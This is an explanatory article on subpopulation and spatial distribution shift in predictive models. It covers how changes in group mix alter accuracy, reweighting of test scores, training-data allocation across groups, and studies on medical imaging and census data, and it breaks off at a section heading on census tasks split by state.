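# Subpopulation and spatial shift: how a changed mix of people or places affects prediction

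## What is a subpopulation shift, and how does it change a model's score?

A subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of people, places or other groups between a predictive model's training data and the population on which it is later used. The groups stay the same, and only their shares change. A lender might train a credit model on the records of mostly young applicants and then apply it to mostly older ones. A health service might take a screening tool from a city clinic and use it across a region with many more rural patients. Subpopulation shift is a type of dataset shift, a term from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela (2009). Dataset shift covers every case in which the joint distribution of features and outcomes differs between training and use.

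Developers usually summarise a model by its average accuracy on a test set. This average depends on both the model and the test population, so the same model can score well in one population and poorly in another.

### Features, labels and risk

The features of a case, also called covariates and written X, are all the information the model receives about it, such as age, occupation, blood pressure or the pixels of a photograph. The label, Y, is the outcome to predict, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A loss function assigns each prediction a number that measures how bad it is. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the simplest one, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk is the average loss over a population. With this loss, risk equals the probability of a wrong answer, and accuracy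 is one minus the risk.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Every training case counts equally, so a group that makes up 2% of the cases gets 2% of the weight.

A group is a part of the population that shares an attribute such as age band, sex or region. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also allows groups to be defined by label, so that "women with the disease" and "women without it" count as two groups. This finer definition helps when an attribute and the label are spuriously correlated in the training data. For example, Waterbirds, a standard image test set, pairs two kinds of bird with two kinds of background, and most birds appear against their expected background. By the paper's count, the largest of the four bird-and-background groups holds 73.0% of the 4,795 training images,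 and the smallest holds 56 images, or 1.2%. The mix is the list of all the groups' shares, which add up to one.

### Source and target as mixtures

Call the population behind the training data the source and the population of use the target. Let D(g) stand for the distribution of features and labels inside group g, α(g) for the group's share of the source and β(g) for its share of the target. Then

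source = Σ α(g) × D(g)

target = Σ β(g) × D(g)

where Σ means a sum over all groups. Yang and colleagues write the problem this way, and so do Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arose in real applications. The same D(g) stands in both lines, and this is the whole content of the assumption. A 70-year-old woman drawn at random from the source is statistically the same as one drawn from the target; there are just more or fewer of her.

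Real data can depart from this picture in two ways. First, the target may contain a group with no training data, so that α(g) is zero but β(g) is not. Koh and colleagues call this domain generalisation when the target consists entirely of such groups, as in their tumour dataset, where the training and test slides come from different hospitals. Second, the distribution within a group may change. For example, people over 60 can be healthier in one city than in another.

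The distinction between a changed mix of groups and the arrival of new groups is not sharp. A group that makes up one in ten thousand training cases is technically present, but so rare that it is practically new. For similar reasons, Koh and colleagues treat several of their datasets as hybrids. Their satellite images come from the same world regions in training and testing, but the test images are from later years. The regions can therefore differ only in their share of the data, while the later years count as new groups.

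Authors also define "subpopulation shift" differently. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) uses the term only for test groups that never occur in training. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as a change in the data within a subgroup. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which kind of change each experiment contained, because a method that handles a new mix of familiar groups may not help with an unfamiliar group.

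### X-shift, label shift and Y|X-shift

A separate vocabulary describes shifts without mentioning groups, only in terms of what happened to the features, the label and the relationship between them.

In an X-shift, or covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the link from features to outcome stays the same. For example, the target may have more nurses and fewer farmers, but a nurse of a given age and schooling is as likely as before to earn over $50,000. In a Y|X-shift, the link changes, so people with identical records have different outcome rates in source and target. In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with a given outcome have the same mix of features as before. This fits problems where the outcome causes the features. An epidemic, for instance, makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues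 call label shift "prior probability shift" and use "concept shift" for a change in the link alone.

These categories overlap more than their formulas suggest. Under label shift, the same kind of cough is more likely to mean disease during the epidemic than after it, so the probability of the outcome given the features changes too. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine the standard ways groups can differ. They find that, if there is no bias in how people enter the data, covariate shift is the only one under which a person's group adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known.

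How a changed mix of groups is classified in this scheme depends on what the data record. Suppose that, among people of the same age, schooling and occupation, 60% of those in cities and 30% of those in the countryside earn more than $50,000. If 80% of these people live in cities, 54% of the whole group earn that much. If 20% do, the figure is 36%. In a dataset with a column for city or countryside, this change is an X-shift, because the share of high earners within each value of that column stays the same. Without the column, the same change is a Y|X-shift, because people with identical records now have a different rate of high earnings. If the groups are the outcomes themselves, a changed mix is a label shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) covers groups that combine label and attribute. In its model, the joint frequency of the label and some features changes, while the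 distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those features, stays the same.

A spatial shift is any difference in distribution between the places where a model was trained and the places where it is used, and it can involve several kinds of change at once. Another state may have an older population, a higher poverty rate, different wages for the same job and an industry that the first state lacks. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) gives a small real example of an income model trained in New York and used in South Dakota, where both the features and their relationship to income differ.

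Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote in 2012 that such combined shifts were rarer than the pure kinds, and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve. Combined shifts have not proved rare in geographical data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, assume that real shifts contain both X-shift and Y|X-shift. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) found that shifts between US states satisfy the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions only approximately. Theoretical work also addresses combined shifts. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses those that arise when a label shift and a covariate shift follow one another. These papers don't establish which description suits a given pair of places. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses income data from US states as a stress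 test because nobody knows in advance which model of the shift will fit.

### The change in risk, group by group

Now fix a model and let R(g) be its risk on group g. Risk is an average, and the average over a mixture is the weighted average of its parts. So the source risk is Σ α(g) × R(g), the target risk is Σ β(g) × R(g), and subtraction gives

target risk − source risk = Σ [β(g) − α(g)] × R(g).

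The change in the model's score is the sum, over all groups, of the group's new share minus its old share, multiplied by the model's risk on that group. This holds for any type of model and any loss, provided that the score is an average over cases and the group risks stay the same.

How large can the sum get? Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, answer with an exact factorisation. Shares add up to one before and after, so whatever some groups gain, others lose. Call the total that changes hands s. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in share, which is the total variation distance between the two mixes. The change in risk is then s times a difference: the average risk of the groups that gained, weighted by how much each gained, minus the same average for the groups that lost.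 Both averages lie between the lowest and the highest group risk, so their difference cannot exceed the range between those two. Dividing by the range leaves a number A between −1 and 1, and

target risk − source risk = s × (highest group risk − lowest group risk) × A.

The alignment A is 1 when all the lost share comes from the group with the lowest risk and all the gained share goes to the group with the highest. It is −1 in the opposite case, and near 0 when the movements cancel or happen between groups of similar risk. The score therefore changes a lot only when the mix changes a lot, the groups' risks differ widely, and share moves mostly from low-risk groups to high-risk ones or the reverse.

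The effect of a shift depends on which groups gain and lose share, as a made-up example shows. Suppose three groups have error rates of 5%, 10% and 30% and make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. The overall error is 9%. If 20 points of share move from the first group to the second, it rises to 10%. If they move from the first group to the third instead, it rises to 14%. The distance between the old and new mix is 0.2 in both cases, but the error rises five times as much in the second. So a measure of how far a population has drifted, which can be computed without labels, gives only an upper limit on the change in score, and even that limit requires knowing the spread of the groups' error rates.

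With two groups, the alignment is always complete, and the change in risk is the change in one group's share times the gap between the two groups' risks. The gap can therefore be calculated from the other two numbers. In 2023 Liu and colleagues tested income classifiers on two samples of Californians. People aged 25 or under made up 80% of the source sample and 20% of the target. Accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points from source to target, and their decomposition attributed none of the fall to a changed link between features and income. If the people within each age band were alike in the two samples, the model must have been about 19 points less accurate on the older group (11.2 divided by the 0.6 change in share). A likely reason is that few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, which makes their incomes easy to guess.

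Newer models also have this problem. Kim and colleagues ran a simulation with TabPFN, a network pretrained on many artificial tables that predicts new rows from labelled examples. Two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups 5% each, while each of the four made up 25% of the test data. Accuracy was about 66% averaged over the four groups and about 31% on the worst group. The distance between the two mixes is 0.4. Since no group can score above 100%, the range of accuracies was at most 69 points, so the change of mix alone could have lowered the model's accuracy by at most about 28 points (0.4 × 69). The imbalance in the training data also helped create that range, but this is a separate mechanism from the change of mix.

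### Two models that change places

A change in the mix of groups can also reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A is right on 95% of the majority and 70% of the minority, and model B is right on 90% of the majority and 85% of the minority. A developer who tests both on a population with a 10% minority will prefer A.

| Minority share | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
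| 10% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| 25% | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 87.5% |

At an even split, B leads by five points, although neither model has changed. If the minority share is m, A scores 95 − 25m and B scores 90 − 5m, so their scores are equal when 20m = 5, at a minority share of one quarter. Between the first row and the last, the minority share rises by 40 points. A's score falls by ten points because its gap between the groups is 25 points, and B's falls by two because its gap is 5.

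Pairs like this do occur in practice. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023) notes that classifiers built in different ways tend to do better on different subpopulations, and proposes choosing among them case by case. A leaderboard ranking by average accuracy may therefore not hold for a different mix of subpopulations. To choose between A and B in the example, a developer only needs to know whether the future minority share will be above or below 25%. A developer who doesn't know can compare worst-group accuracy, which is 70% for A and 85% for B and doesn't depend on the mix. But this measure ignores the size of the worst-served group, so where the minority is 10%, choosing B means three more errors per hundred people overall than choosing A.

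### When the outcome becomes rare

Label shift can change the share of a test's alarms that are correct, which average accuracy hides. For example, a screening test might have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80 of every 100 people with the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it doesn't flag 90 of every 100 healthy people. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 10% are ill, the test correctly flags 80 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, so 80 of its 170 alarms, or 47%, are correct. If 2% of the group are ill instead, it correctly flags 16 of the 20 ill people and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy people, so 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

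Accuracy, meanwhile, has risen slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%. The identity gives the same answer with the ill and the healthy as the two groups, because eight points of share have moved from a group with 20% errors to a group with 10% errors. A doctor who has to follow up the alarms sees something quite different, because their experience depends on the share of alarms that are correct. The simple identity does not apply to that share, because it is an average over the people the test flags, and the mix of those people depends on the prevalence as well as on the test.

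The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and Pfohl and colleagues explain when they do. Under label shift, ill people have the same distribution of features in every group, so a fixed rule that uses only those features flags the same fraction of them in each group, whether the model is good or bad. This can fail if the model also receives group membership as an input, because the rule may then treat the same symptoms differently in different groups. It can also fail if the disease is milder in the new population, because the cases themselves have changed.

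Their analysis also implies that even the best possible predictor will generally show unequal accuracy, sensitivity or share of alarms that are correct when groups differ in prevalence or features. A gap between groups is a reason to look for a cause, but it does not by itself prove that the model is defective. Equal scores also do not prove that the model is fair.

Prevalence also affects which model is best. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with two classes and a single feature, which follows a bell curve of the same width in each class. When the classes are equally common, the best cut-off lies midway between the two curves. When one class grows to 80% of cases, the best cut-off moves towards the rarer class, and a classifier that keeps the old cut-off makes more errors than it needs to. A model can therefore still score well after a shift, but less well than it would with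 a small adjustment.

### Re-weighting a test score to a known mix

If the target mix is known, the identity can be used to estimate the model's accuracy on the target. This involves measuring accuracy separately on each group in a labelled test set from the source, then averaging the results using the target's shares. For model A and a target with a 40% minority, the estimate is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70, or 85%. Weighting each test case by β(g)/α(g) gives the same figure. If the test set has a 10% minority, each majority case gets a weight of 2/3 and each minority case a weight of 4. Either calculation requires only head counts from the target, which a census often provides, and no labels.

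Reweighting the test set to match a new mix can make the estimated score noisier. If the test set has 1,000 cases, 100 of them from the minority, the minority accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, against 0.7 for the majority. At the original mix, the minority accuracy gets a weight of one tenth, and the overall standard error is 0.8 points. At a 40% minority share, the overall standard error rises to 1.9 points. Survey statisticians summarise this loss of precision with the unequal-weighting effect, which is the mean of the squared weights divided by the square of their mean. Here it is 2, so by this rule of thumb the weighted test set is about as precise as an unweighted one half its size. With only 20 minority cases, the standard error of the minority accuracy would exceed ten points.

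Re-weighting loses almost no precision when every cell has plenty of data and the correction is small. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) re-weighted a large set of artificial personal profiles to match a reference population across 204 cells of sex, age group and region. The smallest cell held 246 records. The weights ran from 0.874 to 1.235, and the unequal-weighting effect was 1.0021, where 1 would mean no loss. An empty cell would have blocked the method, since no weight can make up for missing cases. Raking, a cruder technique that matches only the separate totals for sex, age group and region, needs less data but left some of the difference in the combined cells uncorrected.

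Reweighting gets harder when each person is described by more features, because some combinations of features then occur almost only in one population. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) points out that the usual inverse-probability weights become unstable for those combinations. It instead uses weights that favour the kinds of people found in both groups. The estimate is steadier, but it describes the population in which the two groups overlap rather than the whole target population.

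Choosing the groups involves a similar trade-off. *Mandoline* (2021) estimates a target score by re-weighting labelled data according to slices that the user specifies. In its analysis, the estimate's bias depends on how well the slices capture what changed, and its variance depends on the amount of data and on how the labelled and target distributions relate. Coarse slices each hold more data than fine ones, so they give steadier estimates, but those estimates may correct for the wrong thing.

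No amount of data helps if the group risks themselves change. Write R′(g) for the risk on group g in the target. The full difference is then

target risk − source risk = Σ [β(g) − α(g)] × R(g) + Σ β(g) × [R′(g) − R(g)].

Re-weighting captures the first sum and sets the second to zero. If model A's accuracy on the minority is 60% in the new place instead of 70%, its true score at a 40% minority share is 81%, but the re-weighted estimate is still 85%, with the same standard error. This error can be detected only with labels from the target.

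Pfohl and colleagues' results indicate that, for a model that uses only the features, the second sum should be zero under covariate shift if the groups are fine enough to hold the features fixed, and under label shift if the groups are the outcomes. They find no such guarantee under a general change in the link between features and outcome. The second sum can be large. When Liu and colleagues applied a Californian income model to Puerto Rico in 2023, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and they attributed 89% of the fall to Y|X-shift. By that estimate, re-weighting the Californian test data to Puerto Rico's mix of recorded features would have failed to predict about nine points of the fall.

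## Does a group do better when more of its data is used in training?

The calculations so far took each group's risk as given, but those risks depend on the training data. When a model predicts poorly for a group, the usual advice is to collect more examples of that group. This works when the training data has few examples of the group and the group differs from the others in ways the model has to learn. In many other cases more examples change little, and in a few they make predictions worse.

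### Four ways a model comes to serve a group badly

Yang and colleagues treat each input x as a combination of core features, which carry the lasting information about the label, and attributes a, such as sex or background, whose frequencies can vary. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

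The core factor measures how strongly the core features indicate the label. The attribute factor compares how common the attribute is among cases with the same core features and that label with how common it is among all cases with the same core features. The class factor, P(y), is the frequency of the label. Yang and colleagues assume that the core factor stays the same between training and use, so problems come from the attribute and class factors. They derive four basic mechanisms of shift from this.

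In a **spurious correlation**, the attribute goes with one label in training but not in use. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, so many X-rays of the condition also show a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found in two public X-ray collections that classifiers were more likely to call an image negative if it showed no drain. They did worse on pneumothorax patients without drains and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. For example, if drains appeared in 60% of images with pneumothorax and 5% of images without it, and the lungs alone suggested a 50% probability of pneumothorax, seeing a drain would raise that probability to 92% and seeing none would lower it to 30%. The model is therefore most likely to miss pneumothorax in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

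**Attribute imbalance** means that some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, whatever the label. In MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, the largest combination of attribute and label makes up 22.6% of the training images, and the smallest makes up 2.6%.

**Class imbalance** means that one label is much rarer than another. In MIMICNotes, a dataset for predicting from clinical notes whether a patient will die, the smallest group has 676 of the 16,149 training cases. If 10% of training patients die and a note fits both outcomes equally well, the model gives a 10% chance of death, but it would give 50% if the two outcomes were equally common in training.

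In **attribute generalisation**, a group is absent from training, so the model has to rely on core features. NICO++, an image collection with 60 classes and six attributes, has 811 training images in its largest group and none in its smallest.

Real datasets often combine these mechanisms. Yang and colleagues find spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance together in Waterbirds.

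### Why a small share can hurt

Rarity alone does not change the attribute factor. If an attribute occurs in 1% of ill people and 1% of healthy people with the same core features, the factor is 1, just as it would be if everyone had the attribute. A small share of the training data harms predictions for a group because the model is fitted mostly to other groups and because estimates from few examples are poor.

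When groups need different answers and the model cannot tell them apart, it has to compromise, and the mix of groups in the training data can determine which group the answer suits. In the earlier income example, 60% of city people were high earners, compared with 30% of country people with identical records. Without a column for place, the model has to give them all the same answer. If 80% of the training cases come from cities, the most accurate answer is "high", which is right for 60% of city people and 30% of country people. If only 20% come from cities, the most accurate answer is "low", which is right for 40% of city people and 70% of country people.

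*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves more generally that unequal group sizes alone can create a gap between groups, even if each group's distribution stays fixed. The gap grows at least in proportion to how far the majority's share exceeds one half. The proof requires that, just below the decision boundary, members of the smaller group be more likely to be positive than members of the larger group with the same features, by a margin that does not vanish. This condition is harder to meet when the outcome is less common in the smaller group.

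### A scaling model for group risk

Poor estimates are the more familiar problem, since a model learns little about a group from a handful of cases. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe this with a formula. If a training set has n cases, of which n_g come from group g, the group's risk is roughly

R(g) ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

where σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

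The own-group term, σ² × n_g^(−p), is the error that only data from the group can reduce. A large σ means there is much about the group that the model cannot learn from other groups, and p sets how quickly this error falls as n_g grows. The pooled term, τ² × n^(−q), shrinks with every added case, whichever group it comes from. The floor, δ, is the error that remains however much data of the same kind a developer collects.

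Simple cases show where the terms come from. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data cannot help, so τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, σ is zero. Rolf and colleagues analyse an intermediate case, a linear model in which two groups share slopes but have different intercepts. Both groups' data help to estimate the slopes, but only a group's own data help to estimate its intercept. The expected squared error is the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/n_g plus a remainder of order d/n, where d is the number of features. The 1 corresponds to the floor, the 1/n_g to the own-group term with p = 1, and the remainder to the pooled term.

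### The best allocation for average risk

Suppose a developer can afford n cases and wants the lowest average risk in a population where group g has share γ(g). Let α(g) be the group's share of the training set, so that n_g = α(g) × n. The pooled term and the floor do not depend on how the cases are divided. If σ and p are the same for all groups, the developer only has to minimise

Σ γ(g) × α(g)^(−p)

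with the shares α(g) adding up to one. At the minimum, moving a little share from one group to another brings no gain, so the marginal benefit p × γ(g) × α(g)^(−p−1) must be equal for all groups. Solving for α(g) gives

α(g) proportional to γ(g)^(1/(p+1)).

When p = 1, each group's share of the training set should be proportional to the square root of its share of the population. For a 10% minority, the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, a ratio of one to three, so the minority should make up 25% of the training set. The table shows the own-group error, in percentage points, for 1,000 training cases and σ² = 10.

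| Minority share of training set | Minority | Majority | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Over-representing the minority can lower the average error because an extra case reduces a group's error more when the group has 100 cases than when it has 900. An even split gives the same average error as a proportional sample but cuts the minority's error to a fifth, an improvement that a developer who tracks only the average would miss.

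The 25% figure depends on the assumptions. The best share is about 19% with p = 0.5 and about 14% with p = 0.2. If the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, the best share at p = 1 rises to 40%. If the minority's σ is zero, the best share is zero, because the model can learn everything it needs from the majority's data.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets of images, book reviews, online-course records and census records. The curves followed the main trends, but the estimated p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54 and often differed between groups in the same dataset, which breaks the assumption behind the square-root rule. The own-group term shrinks slowly at these values, since halving it takes four times the data at p = 0.5 and 32 times at p = 0.2. As in the table, average loss hardly changed over a wide middle range of allocations, while the losses of individual groups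 could change considerably. Reweighting or resampling during training partly made up for a poor allocation, but a good allocation did better.

They also used the formula to plan how to divide a new sample between groups. From a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews in each of two genres, they predicted which allocation would give the lowest loss on the genre with the higher loss. Averaged over ten trials, the predicted allocation did better on that measure than both proportional and equal sampling, without raising the average loss. But the individual predictions varied widely with the reviews in the pilot. For a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

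### When more images of women did not help women

Medical images have provided counterexamples to the scaling model, in which more data from a group can never harm that group. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray classifiers on sets of equal size that contained 0%, 50% or 100% women. The mix strongly affected results for some diseases. But for pneumothorax in the NIH collection, the classifiers did better on men at all three mixes, even when trained only on images of women. In a second collection, CheXpert, the pattern for pneumothorax was reversed.

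The gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two fifths of each image to test whether breast tissue was obscuring the lungs. A physical cause should also have favoured the same sex in both collections. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on, which points to something in the NIH images or labels. Software had extracted the labels from written reports, and it could turn "no change from previous" into "no finding" for a patient who was still ill. Weng and colleagues found signs that such errors were more common in NIH, but they did not establish that the errors caused the gap.

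*Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (Čevora, Glocker and Bai, 2024) studied software that outlines organs in abdominal CT scans. The researchers trained models on equal numbers of scans from only men or only women, and scored them by how much their outlines overlapped with manual ones. In the AMOS collection, the model trained on men outlined women's left kidneys 1.25% better than the model trained on women. Training on women instead of men did not improve the results for men. In the TotalSegmentator collection, it made the overlap for men's kidneys about 6% worse.

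Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety among the scanned organs matters more than the patients' recorded sex. In TotalSegmentator, kidney volume had a standard deviation of 80 ml among men and 69 ml among women, so the men's scans may have covered more of the shapes that occur in both sexes. This hypothesis is based on a correlation in two collections, and unrecorded differences in scanners or patients could also contribute to that correlation. If it is right, a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still lack the anatomical variety that a model needs.

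### Eleven allocations in four datasets

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested the effect of allocation more systematically. They trained a base model on a random part of each dataset, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) separately on eleven new sets of equal size. One group's share of the set ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. They repeated this for several attributes in each of four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They ran each allocation nine times.

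They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the fine-tuning set. In the three real-world datasets the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group goes from none of the set to all of it. The same attribute could matter in one dataset and not in another. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the slope for sex was 0.004 in the chest X-rays and 0.058 in the skin photographs, and the slope for the source of the skin photographs was 0.129. Random splits gave slopes of up to 0.01 in size, so the figure for sex in the X-rays is indistinguishable from no effect.

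Alloula and colleagues found that none of three common explanations for these differences consistently predicted the slopes. The explanations were that a group gains more from extra data if it was rare in the base model's training data, if the base model performed poorly on it, or if one label dominates within it. X-rays showing support devices, for example, made up under a quarter of the data, yet increasing their share brought little benefit. Among the online comments, however, the slopes correlated strongly with the base model's accuracy on the group (0.93) and with class imbalance (0.95 in absolute value). In the X-rays, the slopes correlated moderately with base accuracy (0.52). In the skin photographs, none of the three factors had a detectable link to the slopes.

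### The latent separation hypothesis

Their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is that a group's share of the training data matters to the extent that the network represents the two groups differently. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes just before its final layer. If X-rays of ill men and ill women produce nearly the same numbers, a final layer that learns from men will also work for women, and σ in the scaling model would be close to zero.

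They support this with a theorem. Take all test cases with a given label and compare the representations of the two groups. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that the groups give to any set of representations. If this distance is at most ε for both labels, then for any two final layers trained on different allocations,

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

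For a given label, the distribution of each group's representations is within ε of the overall distribution, so a final layer's accuracy on the group is within ε of its accuracy on everyone with that label. The difference in accuracy between two final layers on the group is therefore within 2ε of their difference on everyone with that label.

The theorem assumes that the representation stays fixed, and it covers only two labels and two groups. A small distance guarantees that allocation matters little, but allocation may also matter little when the distance is large. The guarantee can also be weak. In the digit experiment, the distance was 0.17 between digits below five and the rest, and about half that between red and green digits. Colour had almost no effect, yet the bound allows a change of about 17 points.

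The bound holds for plain accuracy only if the two groups also have the same rate of positive labels. Suppose the representation carries no information, so that ε is zero, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B are positive. A final layer trained on A alone always predicts "positive", and one trained on B alone always predicts "negative". Both are 50% accurate on an even mix of the groups, so the bound implies that group A's accuracy is the same with either layer. In fact it is 80% with the layer trained on A and 20% with the layer trained on B. This problem disappears if accuracy is measured separately on positive and negative cases and then averaged, which is the measure Alloula and colleagues report in their experiments.

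The experiments go further than the theorem. Separation correlated with sensitivity to allocation in all three real-world datasets, and it still did when whole networks were retrained, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93. In two large radiology models, each pretrained on over a million images and then fine-tuned, separation was greatest for imaging attributes such as the view. Balancing the data on these attributes raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race did little. The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is weaker. A training penalty that reduced separation by about 13% lowered one slope only from 0.01 to 0.00. Estimates of separation are also unreliable for small groups, and the smallest group in the skin photographs had only 60 cases.

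All these experiments kept the total number of training cases fixed, so every added case from one group replaced a case from the other. A slope of zero therefore means that the two groups' data are interchangeable, and more data could still help.

### Unbalanced mixes that match balanced ones

Balance can also be unnecessary when group shares do affect accuracy. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four groups, defined by two labels and a two-valued attribute. They used a mathematical model with bell-shaped features to calculate the average of the four group accuracies for over 100,000 training mixes. The balanced mix scored 0.921, but a tenth of the mixes scored above 0.918, including some that were far from balanced.

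They then trained networks on 343 mixes of each of four datasets and found the same pattern. In a version of Waterbirds, the balanced mix scored 0.953 and the best tenth of mixes scored between 0.959 and 0.966. Picking the best of 343 single runs favours runs that scored high by chance, so they repeated top-scoring mixes with three random seeds. These mixes then scored between 0.954 and 0.965, which still matched or exceeded the balanced score.

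Pan and colleagues also calculated which change in the mix would raise average group accuracy fastest. From three skewed starting points in each dataset, they compared following this route with moving straight towards balance. After 15 steps, their route gave higher worst-group accuracy in all twelve comparisons, including 84.2% against 79.7% in one Waterbirds case. They chose starting points where their theory predicted a clear difference, so the typical advantage is probably smaller. The method relies on an estimate of how easily the network can distinguish each attribute, and it becomes hard to compute with many groups.

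The mix of groups still matters. Training on one of the skewed Waterbirds sets, with 28 images in the smallest group and 6,404 in the largest, gave a worst-group accuracy of 37.6%. Cutting every group to 28 images raised it to 83.7%. Keeping about 200 images in two of the groups and about 28 in the others gave 84.8%, and average group accuracy rose from 77.7% to 90.1%. This last set was about four times as large as the exactly balanced one, which had left out useful data, and its size may account for much of the gain.

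### Adding data from elsewhere

A developer who wants more cases from a small group often has to take them from another hospital or study, and the new cases may differ from the old ones in more than group membership. Rolf and colleagues found an example in a collection of skin images, where one study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All of SONIC's images were benign, and many showed coloured patches that made them easy to recognise. Leaving SONIC out of training raised the AUROC on the other studies, which is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, from 0.890 to 0.905.

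The same problem occurs in hospital data. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's data lowered worst-group performance in 43% of cases, even though the added data came from the hospital where the model was tested. It attributes this to spurious correlations that appear when datasets are combined. For example, if one hospital has sicker patients, a model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe a trade-off between the benefit of a larger training set and the harm from a shift in its distribution.

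In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) looked for a rule for choosing which data to add. They trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from each of 12 US hospitals, then added up to 1,000 from another hospital. A rise in an ethnic group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with the model's accuracy for that group. Neither the number of added patients from the group nor their similarity to the group's patients at the target hospital predicted accuracy any better. However, each test set had only 400 patients, so the smaller groups' results were noisy and modest benefits could have gone unnoticed.

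Accuracy did track the difference between the share of a group that the model flagged and the share that actually had the outcome. Part of this link is arithmetic. If a model flags 30% of a group and only 10% have the outcome, it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. The finding is still a useful reason to check whether new data would pull the model's predictions away from the group's true rate. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining added data with recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities after training.

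### When to collect more, and when to fix the data

Collecting more data from a group is the right remedy when the own-group term is large. The clearest case is a group that is absent or nearly absent from training and that the model represents differently from other groups. A developer can test for this by training on increasing numbers of the group's cases and measuring the group's error on a reliable test set. If the error is still falling steeply, more cases should help. If it has levelled off well above the error of other groups, a shortage of the group's data is probably not the cause.

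When the training data contain a spurious correlation, which cases are added matters more than how many. Adding X-rays of pneumothorax patients would leave the misleading link between drains and pneumothorax intact if drains were as common in the new images as in the old ones. It is more useful to add X-rays of patients who have pneumothorax but no drain, and of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

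Collecting more data from a group does not help when the labels are poor, because the model learns the errors too. If the test labels contain the same errors, the group's measured accuracy may even rise as the model gets better at reproducing them. Relabelling a sample of the group's cases by hand is a sensible step before paying for thousands more. Rolf and colleagues warn that an allocation chosen to maximise accuracy on flawed labels does not serve the group's real interests. They also point out that targeted collection can subject the group to surveillance or bypass its members' consent.

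When a relevant measurement is missing, adding more cases cannot reduce error below a certain level. *Data-IQ* (2022) examined records with the same features but different outcomes. The proportion of these ambiguous cases increased as the dataset grew, because more people shared the same recorded features. In the income example, a single answer cannot suit both city and country people, however many records are added. Adding a column for place lets the model answer "high" for one group and "low" for the other. These answers are right for 60% of city people and 70% of country people, whatever their shares of the training data.

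## Why do predictions from census and traffic records get worse in another state or city?

A census record or an accident report reduces each case to a fixed set of columns. Anything the columns leave out can vary from place to place, so people with similar records may have different outcomes in another state (a Y|X-shift). The new state may also have more of the people whose outcomes a model already predicted poorly (an X-shift). These problems call for different remedies, so it is worth measuring how much each one reduces accuracy.

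### Census tasks split by state

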